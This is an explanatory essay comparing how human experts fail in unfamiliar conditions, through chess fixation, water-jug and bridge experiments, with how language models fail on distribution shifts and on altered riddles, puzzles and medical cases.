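# How human expertise fails in unfamiliar conditions, and what this predicts about AI systems

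## Expertise, learned heuristics and kinds of novelty

Expertise is reliably better performance on the characteristic tasks of a field, gained through long practice. Most psychological research on expertise is about how people become experts and what experts know. Less of it is about how experts perform when conditions change. Some experts adapt quickly, and others do worse than their skill would suggest.

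A similar problem arises with artificial neural networks, which also learn from large numbers of examples and then encounter situations that differ from them. Some of the human findings may apply to AI systems, while others may depend on features that only people have, such as a body that tires. One way to find out is to compare the results of each kind of experiment on people with those of the AI test closest to it in design.

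### Routine and adaptive expertise

In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, Ericsson treats the ability to reproduce superior results on representative tasks as the essence of expert performance. Chess masters almost always beat recreational players in tournaments, and medical specialists diagnose diseases correctly far more often than advanced students do. Reputation is poor evidence of such superiority, because people whose peers call them experts sometimes do no better than novices at picking stocks, forecasting or treating psychotherapy patients. Since people who do no better than novices under the usual conditions have no expertise to lose in unfamiliar ones, any study of how expertise breaks down must begin by showing that its subjects normally perform well.

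Long practice changes how people work. Experts store familiar patterns in memory as single units linked to a typical response, which psychologists call chunks, and much of what they do acquires automaticity, meaning that it has become fast, effortless and hard to suppress. But practice does not give everyone the same thing. Hatano and Inagaki (1984), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, separated two outcomes. Routine expertise is fast, accurate performance on familiar kinds of problem by established procedures. Adaptive expertise is the ability to keep performing at an expert level, or to invent new procedures, when the problem or conditions are new. (Later authors usually cite the version that appeared as a book chapter in 1986.)

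Hatano and Inagaki's reason for drawing the distinction came from the study of child development. In a familiar environment, people can get by very well on procedures without understanding why they work. Hatano and Inagaki wanted to know whether repeating a procedure ever leads to that understanding. They argued that it sometimes does, and that at other times it only makes people faster. As long as the environment stays stable, an observer can't tell people who understand the procedure from people who are only fast at it, and will call both experts.

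Their examples come from growing plants. A rice farmer faces weather that varies from year to year and plants that differ in growth and resistance to disease. The farmer has to keep adjusting, sees what each adjustment does, and builds up what Hatano and Inagaki call conceptual knowledge, roughly a picture of what the plant is like and why each step helps it. The farmer can reason from that knowledge when an unusual season or a plant disease arrives. An amateur gardener may repeatedly raise Saint Paulia flowers by following a prescription in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity automatically, and never learn which conditions suit the flower or what the fertiliser contains. If the controls fail, the gardener has to rely on trial and error.

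These growers are only illustrations, and Hatano and Inagaki called the evidence on what separates the two courses scanty. Decades later, Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014), in *How experts deal with novel situations*, searched two decades of publications and found 21 studies that met their criteria. According to them, routine and adaptive experts have the same extent of knowledge and perform equally well on familiar tasks, so they differ only on unfamiliar ones. They also note that researchers in this area do not select participants for a record of superior performance. Several studies relied on questionnaires about behaviour at work, such as handling emergencies or uncertain situations. Much of the literature on adaptive expertise therefore concerns experienced employees and engineering students, and provides limited evidence about people at the top of a field.

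The concept of adaptive expertise also risks being circular. If success in new conditions is the only sign of adaptive expertise, then adaptive expertise cannot explain the success. Hatano and Inagaki avoided this problem by proposing separate signs of understanding, which researchers can check for before conditions change. A person who understands a skill can explain why it works, or can at least tell suitable variations of it from unsuitable ones.

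### How a neural network picks up heuristics

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the program produces an answer for each example. The training procedure compares this with the right answer and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over millions of examples, the errors shrink. A language model's training begins the same way, using text as the examples and the next word or piece of a word as the right answer.

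This procedure strengthens whatever regularity in the examples lowers the error. The result is a learned heuristic, a rule for responding that is picked up from examples or feedback and works in the conditions where it was learned, whether or not it tracks what makes an answer right. People have learned heuristics too, such as the gardener's prescription. The training distribution is the range of situations from which a person or model learned, together with how often each occurred.

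In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned a rule about location. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the pictures indicated that people would want the rule about shape.

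Moving the stars and moons produced a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. A single case that differs from the training situations in this way is called out-of-distribution. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes distribution shift as *p*<sub>train</sub> ≠ *p*<sub>test</sub> and classifies shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as with the moved stars. In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes. In concept shift, the relation between input and right answer changes, so the same input calls for a different response.

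Such shifts also cause failures on realistic tasks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia there in its predictions.

A learned heuristic can also be a good rule, or a useful part of one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that many individual neurons, a network's small computing units, each respond to some pattern in the numbers. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to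 other patterns, and the small increases add up until 158 has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found nothing like the column subtraction that children learn at school. The finding shows that correct answers can come from many partial rules. It doesn't establish how current models do arithmetic, because much stronger models have since superseded all four.

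### Five kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new case of a known type. Hatano and Inagaki report that experienced readers of Japanese can quickly infer the meaning of a compound word they have never seen by combining the usual meanings of its characters. In an AI example from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems that were not in its training data were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact.

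Experts have more trouble when a new case misleadingly resembles a known one. A physician who has seen influenza all winter, for example, might mistake a returning traveller's malaria for another case of flu. Psychologists use the terms fixation and the Einstellung effect for failing to find a better answer because a familiar one comes to mind first. Image classifiers make outwardly similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues mention one that labelled a lush, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep.

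Sometimes conditions change but the goal stays the same. A rice farmer in a drought, for example, still wants a harvest. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. For example, they made the directory where an agent would normally save its result read-only, but kept the instructions and the criterion for success the same. They didn't tell the agent about the change, so part of the difficulty was noticing it. A frame is a person's or agent's current understanding of their situation, which directs their attention and action. In these cases, the frame is based on conditions that no longer hold.

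Changing the rules is a form of concept shift because it changes which answers are right. A driver who moves from France to Britain meets the same kind of roundabouts but must go round them the other way. Similarly, suppose a language model is given the prompt "226 − 68 =" and told to treat the numbers as base nine. The correct answer is then 147, but a neuron that still responded to the digits in the usual way would push towards answers between 150 and 180.

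The last kind of novelty is a different field, where the issue is transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance of another. Transfer is called near when the tasks are similar and far when they are dissimilar. Hatano and Inagaki describe abacus masters who calculate on an imagined abacus and can repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but whose memory for letters of the alphabet or names of fruit is ordinary, at about seven items.

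Vafa and colleagues found a comparable limit in their orbit model, even though the new task was much closer to the original one, since both were physics. They gave the model some further training to output the gravitational force on each planet instead of its next position, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula to describe these predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. Evidently, the model could predict positions almost perfectly without anything like Newton's law.

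Networks can also learn in a less piecemeal way. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) returned to the same problem. They gave the transformer continuous coordinates instead of the earlier model's 7,000 bins per axis, added noise during training, and limited how far back the model could look. The model developed internal representations of Newtonian forces when it had only the most recent positions, but fitted ellipses to the whole orbit when it had a long history. Limiting the history relied on knowing that Newton's laws do not need older positions. Still, the result suggests that the heuristics come from particular design choices and are not a fixed property of transformers.

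### New to whom?

Each of these kinds of novelty depends on both the situation and what the performer has practised. A drought that seems extraordinary to a visitor may be the fourth of a farmer's working life. An expert who handles it well may be showing adaptive expertise or repeating what worked last time, and someone watching from a distance can't tell which. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues found little consensus among researchers about what makes a situation novel.

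Judging what is unfamiliar to an AI system is often no easier than it is for a human expert, even though developers choose the training data. Large models go through several stages of training, each with its own data, so *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines "out-of-distribution" relative to a stage. Outsiders often cannot inspect the data from the earliest stage, especially for proprietary models. A model can then look robust because a test resembles its training data, but still fail when the goal or some hidden assumption changes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

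One remedy is to start from a task the performer can demonstrably do and change something the solution depends on. Singh and colleagues did this with solutions produced by GPT-5.5. Another model might solve the same task differently and never encounter the change, so they checked how often attempts encountered it. Across seven models and three sets of tasks, between 90.7% and 99.0% of attempts did.

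### Three ways to measure a drop

Suppose an expert solves 95% of the problems in some field under normal conditions and 70% after a change, while a novice goes from 50% to 40%. The expert's score fell further but is still higher, so it is hard to say who coped better. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is common.

The absolute drop is the score on the original task minus the score on the altered version. When the altered tasks are solvable and the scores are success rates, this drop is the adaptation gap. The proportional drop is the absolute drop divided by the original score. The final score is the score on the altered version, regardless of the original score. The table also includes two real models that Singh and colleagues tested on 87 pairs of original and altered tasks. Newer models have since superseded both.

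| Performer | Original task | Altered task (final score) | Absolute drop | Proportional drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (invented) | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 26% |
| Novice (invented) | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 points | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 points | 53% |

The expert's score fell more than the novice's in both absolute and proportional terms, but the expert's final score was much higher. The two measures rank the models differently, because GPT-5.4-mini lost about twice as many points as GPT-OSS-120B but a smaller share of its original score.

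Even the proportional ranking of the expert and the novice can reverse when the same answers are scored differently. If the test was multiple choice with four options, anyone could score about 25% by guessing. If we count only the points above that level, the expert falls from 70 to 45, a loss of 36%, while the novice falls from 25 to 15, a loss of 40%. By this measure, the novice coped worse.

This is why claims that experts are less flexible so often depend on the choice of measure. Comparing absolute drops tends to make skill look brittle, because someone who starts high has more points to lose. Comparing final scores tends to make it look robust, because some of the expert's advantage usually survives. In the invented example, the expert's lead shrinks from 45 points to 30, so a third of it depended on the usual conditions. That seems more informative than calling the expert "flexible"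 or "inflexible". The final score is the right measure for deciding whom to rely on after a change, while the drop is more useful for working out how much of a skill was tied to the conditions of practice.

The choice of measure doesn't matter when the performer that starts ahead ends up behind. On another set of tasks used by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 fell from 92.7% to 74.7%, so GPT-5.4-mini adapted worse by all three measures. A reversal like this between experts and novices would be the clearest evidence that expertise itself can be a handicap, much stronger than a steeper fall among experts.

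None of these measures shows whether the performer knew that something was wrong. Testing that requires measuring calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An expert whose accuracy drops to 70% but who still claims to be right 95% of the time is more dangerous to rely on than one whose accuracy drops just as far and who says so.

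## Problems that look familiar but need a different answer

Practice can make people worse at a problem than beginners are, and psychologists have known how to produce this effect in the laboratory since the 1940s. They set a problem that brings to mind a well-practised method, but for which a different answer is correct or better. Beginners can do better because they never learned the method, so it can't mislead them.

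### The water jugs

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known version in 1942. Participants had to work out how to measure an amount of water with three jugs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the jugs hold 20, 59 and 4 litres and the target is 31. The solution is to fill the 59-litre jug, then use it to fill the 20-litre jug once and the 4-litre jug twice, which leaves 59 − 20 − 4 − 4 = 31.

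Luchins first gave participants five problems that all had the same kind of solution. In the next two, the practised method still worked, but so did a shorter one. With jugs of 15, 34 and 4 litres and a target of 11, for example, the long method gives 34 − 15 − 4 − 4 = 11, but 15 − 4 gives the same amount. Over 80% of participants kept using the long method. Then came a problem that only the short method could solve. Replacing the 34-litre jug in the example with a 40-litre one would create such a problem, because the long method would leave 17 litres. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64% of participants failed this last problem, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the five practice problems.

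So a little practice made people much worse at something almost everyone could do without it. But solving five problems doesn't make anyone an expert, and the effect of real expertise is unclear in theory. If their responses are automatic, experts should find a familiar one hard to suppress. But they also store more and finer chunks, so they should be quicker to notice that a position or a patient differs from the usual kind.

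### Chess players who miss a faster win

Pertti Saariluoma applied the design to chess in 1990, using the smothered mate, a method that players learn as beginners and remember easily. The attacker gives up the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the square the king needs for its escape. Saariluoma gave 12 players four problems that a smothered mate would solve, then a fifth that it would also solve but that had two shorter solutions. Ten players missed both. The players then practised one of the shorter solutions and tried the fifth problem again. They used the solution they had practised and still missed the other.

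In another of Saariluoma's experiments, six players saw positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Only 11% of the solutions they chose were the better ones, and 67% were the familiar ones. Another six players of matching strength saw almost the same positions, with one piece changed so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of their solutions were the better ones. Evidently the better solутions were not too difficult for players at this level, and the familiar ones had kept the first group from finding them.

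In the first of these experiments, only a master and a grandmaster escaped fixation, which suggested that skill might protect people. But two players are too few to show that, and most of Saariluoma's other players were fairly weak. Bilalić and colleagues therefore repeated the test with players from a wide range of skill. Chess ratings have a mean of about 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so the candidate masters in the study, rated around 2130, were three standard deviations above the average rated player, and the grandmasters were more than five above.

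The test position contained a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Bilalić and colleagues asked players to find the shortest win, gave them unlimited time and had them think aloud. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Three groups of weaker players saw only this second version, to show how hard the shorter mate was to find when the smothered mate was not possible.

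| Level | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter mate, smothered mate available | Found the shorter mate, smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

With the smothered mate on the board, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, masters about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters as badly as Class C players. The two groups in each pair are three standard deviations apart in skill, which is the basis for the study's most quoted result, that a familiar solution made experts perform like players about three standard deviations below them.

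The estimate is rough because it rests on only six grandmasters, six international masters and 11 players at each of the two levels below. Candidate masters and Class C players both scored zero, the lowest possible score, so comparing them is uninformative. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, which gave an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate, an average international master 32%, a master 12% and a candidate master 1%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but it is clear that fixation declined steeply as skill rose.

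The original paper compares more and less expert players, and its abstract states that the more expert the players were, the less prone they were to the effect. Some later summaries report the reverse, perhaps because of the figure of three standard deviations. That figure measures the effect of a distraction on experts by comparing them with weaker players who had no distraction, and does not show whether the effect grows or shrinks with expertise.

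All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution, including those who failed to find one. Grandmasters took a median of seven seconds to find it, while the players who failed gave up after eight or nine seconds. Since the successful players had not searched for longer, Bilalić and colleagues concluded that they succeeded because of what they knew. Stronger players had probably seen the less familiar pattern more often, so it came to mind in the few seconds they spent looking.

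Searching for longer might still have helped the others. Once the bishop had moved, candidate masters needed 120 seconds on average to find the three-move mate, masters 44 and international masters 23. When the smothered mate was available, they had stopped long before that. The familiar solution may have done its damage partly by making it seem reasonable to stop, and not only by hiding the alternative. (Later researchers tracked the eyes of fixated players to find out more about this.)

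### More ordinary positions, and a rule with an exception

A smothered mate is unusually memorable, so Bilalić and colleagues ran a second experiment with more ordinary tactics. They gave 36 different players five minutes to find the best move in each of five positions. All of them found one position easy, but in the other four, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Everyone who missed a best move found it once the familiar alternative was removed. Weaker players who saw only the positions without that alternative scored 91%, 66% and 47%, so the familiar move again made players perform like those roughly three standard deviations below them in skill.

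Strong players sometimes noticed the best move first, so they may never have faced a competing idea in those cases. This does not fully explain their advantage, which remained when Bilalić and colleagues excluded those cases from the three problems in which they occurred. In the remaining cases, the strongest group went on to find the best move 11 times out of 12, masters 13 out of 24 and candidate masters 11 out of 32.

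Fixation depends on the problem as well as the player. In the easy position, all the experts found the best move despite the familiar alternative, while average players chose the familiar move. A player at any level can probably resist a familiar move when the better one is easy enough for them, but even grandmasters missed a few that were harder to find.

In a third experiment, twelve specialists in a particular opening saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a bishop on a different square makes the same plan bad. They solved both. In another position, the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and all seven of the other players missed it. Most of those seven considered the plan but rejected it, misled by the exception they had learned to the usual rule.

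Greater knowledge does not protect people in every task. In a 1998 experiment by Wiley, people who knew more about baseball did worse on a word-association test when the words suggested a baseball answer that was wrong. Bilalić and colleagues reply that a baseball expert is not an expert at word association. That seems right, but it also limits their own result, because the grandmasters were protected by knowing both the familiar answer and the better one in a field they had practised.

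### Riddles without the trick

The closest AI counterpart is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation except that Monday follows Sunday.

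Fascendini and colleagues gave each of nine language models every item ten times, asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 people, each on three original and three altered riddles, and excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. To measure memorisation, they gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word.

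| Performer | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
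| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The models did much better on the originals, and people did much better on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the cases where models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the originals and lowest on the altered versions, where it fell behind much weaker models. Among the chess experts, stronger players did not fall behind weaker ones in this way.

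Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model could reproduce a riddle, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. The practised method in Luchins's experiment also helped people solve familiar problems but hindered them on altered ones. But a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many originals as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved most of the altered ones.

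The human scores don't show that people are more flexible than models. The participants came from a university pool and had no special experience with riddles. They didn't know these ones, so no remembered answer could get in their way. They resemble Luchins's control group, while the models resemble the group that had practised. A fairer test of human flexibility would use people who knew the original riddles by heart.

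Many current models can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model did so in these tests, although they explicitly switched the feature off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the same models would perform with time to check a first answer. Newer models have also superseded the strongest ones in the table.

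### Is it memory, or a reasonable guess?

A model that gives the stock answer to an altered puzzle may not have noticed the change. It may also have taken the change for a typing error, as a helpful person might. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this possibility with 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese. In one original, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.

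Yan and colleagues then added an instruction that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal wording. The average gap across 25 model configurations shrank only from 52 points to 47, so models correcting supposed typing errors can explain at most a small part of it. With the instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems also fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance by disputing what "fair" means in a question about whether a game is fair.

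Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, came closer to isolating memory by editing 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts keeps the same remainder when divided by three. To finish with one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, so the difference between them must be divisible by three from the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is divisible by three.

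The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is now obviously yes, because the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off. The model o1 answered yes, but it adapted the original argument about remainders and never mentioned the pairing. A score based only on final answers would not show this kind of dependence on the original puzzle.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also reworded the trivial problem but kept its logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. Every model in this comparison did better on the reworded version than on the one that resembled the famous puzzle. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The reworded problem plays a similar role to the chess position with the bishop moved. In both cases, a performer who does better without the familiar cue must already have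 been able to solve the problem.

The models did worse than the chess experts in one respect. The smothered mate was slower than the alternative, but it still won the game, and when it stopped working, every expert in the experiment noticed and found the other mate. The models gave the stock answers to altered puzzles even though those answers are usually wrong. A closer human parallel is Luchins's last problem, where the practised method failed and 64% of participants did not find another.

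### Altered medical questions

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice medical questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer. One describes a patient with no brain who takes a drug that prevents blood clots. Medical texts often link such drugs to bleeding in the brain, which this patient cannot have. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. Much stronger models have since replaced all those tested.

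This is one of the few such tests in which the human participants were trained in the field. They were far from immune to fixation, and on the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% to their 36%. But Kim and colleagues had no matched version of each question without the misleading cue, so some errors may have come from the strangeness of the cases or from gaps in knowledge. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the physicians' lead came from resisting fixation.

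A paired design deals with that problem. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases across 49 diseases. Each altered case keeps most of the original patient's story but replaces the few details that distinguish the original diagnosis from its closest rival, so the rival becomes correct. Language models rewrote the cases, and four physicians who reviewed 1,500 pairs judged 96.1% of them valid. The main measure is the trap rate, which is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis to the altered case.

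GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly and had a trap rate of 51.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 53.6% correctly and had a trap rate of 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 42.1% correctly and had a trap rate of 43.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned the usual associations more thoroughly.

The paper's own figures support a weaker claim, that being better at the original cases gave the models no protection on the altered ones. They don't clearly show that it made the models more vulnerable. The trap rate counts only errors that repeat the original diagnosis, so it misses other wrong diagnoses. A more informative measure is how often a model that got the original case right also got the altered one right. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did so about 29% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 20%.

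Chen and colleagues kept a pair of cases only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. These models could often endorse the right diagnosis when it was proposed, but often didn't reach it by themselves. Chen and colleagues do not report how physicians would do on the same cases, so there is no human trap rate to compare with the models' rates.

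Even a change that leaves the medical content alone can lower a model's score a little. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), a set of stress tests, reports that shuffling the answer options on text-only questions lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.0 and o3's by 6.3. An answer's position in a list doesn't affect whether it is true, so the models must have relied partly on some pattern in how such questions look.

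### Do stronger models and longer reasoning help?

More skilled chess players showed less fixation, and results from 2025 suggest something similar for language models. GPT-4o solved 19.6% of Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles, o1 solved 59.8% and o3 solved 74.2%, although their scores on the originals were much closer together, at 75.3%, 86.7% and 87.6%. Yan and colleagues found that models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the altered ones, with a correlation of about 0.72.

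The 2026 riddles don't follow this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on the altered versions than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A larger or newer model may be better at checking an answer against the question, which would help on an altered riddle, but it may also have memorized more answers, which would hurt. Which effect is larger seems to vary between developers' models.

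The evidence on longer reasoning is just as mixed. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, and GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed, and missed three that GPT-4o solved. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tests models on well-known probability puzzles and disguised versions of them. Models without active step-by-step reasoning, including GLM 5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, did worst. But both papers compare different models, which differ in much more than how long they reason.

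Yan and colleagues made the cleaner comparison by testing the same model with and without long reasoning. Long reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the original problems from 77.3% to 80.0%, but its score on the altered ones fell from 26.8% to 25.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 73.7% to 81.9% on the originals but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the altered problems. Both models are from early 2025, and developers have since improved reasoning a great deal, so this result may not hold for current models. It does show that extra steps don't help if the model uses them to work out the details of the wrong solution.

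The kind of alteration probably matters too. The same model, o1, solved 59.8% of Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles but only 29.9% of Yan and colleagues'. The first set had become trivial, while the second required an entirely different idea, and 32 of its 158 puzzles had no solution. The correct response to those 32 is to reject the question, which is very different from the standard solution the model has memorized.

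Bilalić and colleagues' explanation of the chess results suggests why more capable models don't reliably avoid the familiar answer. Grandmasters knew the less familiar mate better than other players did, and that knowledge gave them the alternative they needed. Solving an altered riddle requires hardly any knowledge beyond reading the words as written, so learning thousands more riddles doesn't prepare a model any better for it.

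## Games with altered rules, positions or opponents

Rewording a riddle or a patient's story can change both its difficulty and its correct answer. Games give researchers more control, letting them scatter the pieces, change one rule or introduce an unusual opponent without altering the rest of the game. There is also usually no dispute about who won.

### Memory for scrambled chess positions

The best-known experiment of this kind tested memory rather than play. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then had them rebuild it on another board. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three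 did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, which are groups of pieces remembered as a unit. People can keep only about five chunks in mind at once, but each of a master's chunks can hold four or five pieces. Scattering the pieces breaks up most of these chunks, so the master has to remember pieces almost one at a time, like everyone else.

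Textbooks came to exaggerate the result, presenting it as evidence that experts lose their whole advantage when the material makes no sense. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for at most ten seconds. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one master. Most of the differences were not statistically significant on their own, but ten of the experiments had 13 players or fewer, too few to detect a small effect.

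Skill has only a small effect on recall of random positions. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only about one more from random ones. By this measure, roughly four-fifths of the stronger player's advantage depended on the pieces being in sensible places.

*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) tests for the same effect outside chess, in studies that used shuffled lines of computer code, musical notes and other material. Experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments. Among the studies that reported enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished. The correlation was highest in music, at 0.69, but Sala and Gobet suspect that the music was less thoroughly scrambled.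 Five notes on a stave have far fewer possible arrangements than 25 chess pieces on 64 squares.

Masters probably keep some advantage in recalling random boards because these boards contain a few familiar small groups of pieces, or chunks, by chance, and masters know more of them. A computer simulation supported this explanation, as its recall of random positions improved when it learned more chunks from real games. Gobet and Simon also considered whether masters guess more often, but in their own experiments masters did not put more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. If the chunk explanation is right, masters are using old knowledge on the parts of the scrambled board that happen to be familiar, and have not adapted to the board itself.

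### A new rule in bridge

Remembering a board is only one part of being good at a game. In *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking* (1989), the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested how well people play the card game bridge after a change to the game. In bridge, each of the four players puts down one card in turn, the best card wins the round (called a trick), and the winner plays first in the next.

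Frensch and Sternberg compared experts with novices at a card game after two kinds of change. Surface changes affected only how the game looked, for example by renaming the suits. The deep change affected how it was played: whoever played the lowest card in a trick, rather than the winner, started the next one. The surface changes did little harm to either group. The deep change hurt the experts more than the novices, but the experts still played better.

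Both halves of that result make sense given how experts use the original rule. A good player plans several tricks ahead and will often win one in order to choose what comes next, or lose one on purpose so that an opponent has to start. The new rule ruins such plans. A novice who mostly thinks about the current trick doesn't make them, so the change does less harm. But experts also remember which cards have been played and infer who holds the rest, and they kept these skills because they work just as well whoever plays first.

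Bilalić and colleagues list this study among those that researchers cite as evidence of a tension between expertise and inventive problem solving. The bridge result supports the narrower claim that a change harms experts' performance when their plans depend on what changed, though the novices never overtook the experts.

### How much do people lose in Chess960?

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, is a popular variant of chess that changes the starting position but keeps the goal and the way the pieces move. The pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, with the two sides mirroring each other. Each king must start between its rooks, and each side's bishops must start on squares of different colours. This allows 960 starting positions, including the usual one.

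Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring chess experts' single-use sequence knowledge*, examined how long players of different strengths followed known opening sequences in 76,562 games, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Hardly any of these apply directly when the starting pieces are shuffled, although a master's knowledge of tactics and endgames should still be useful.

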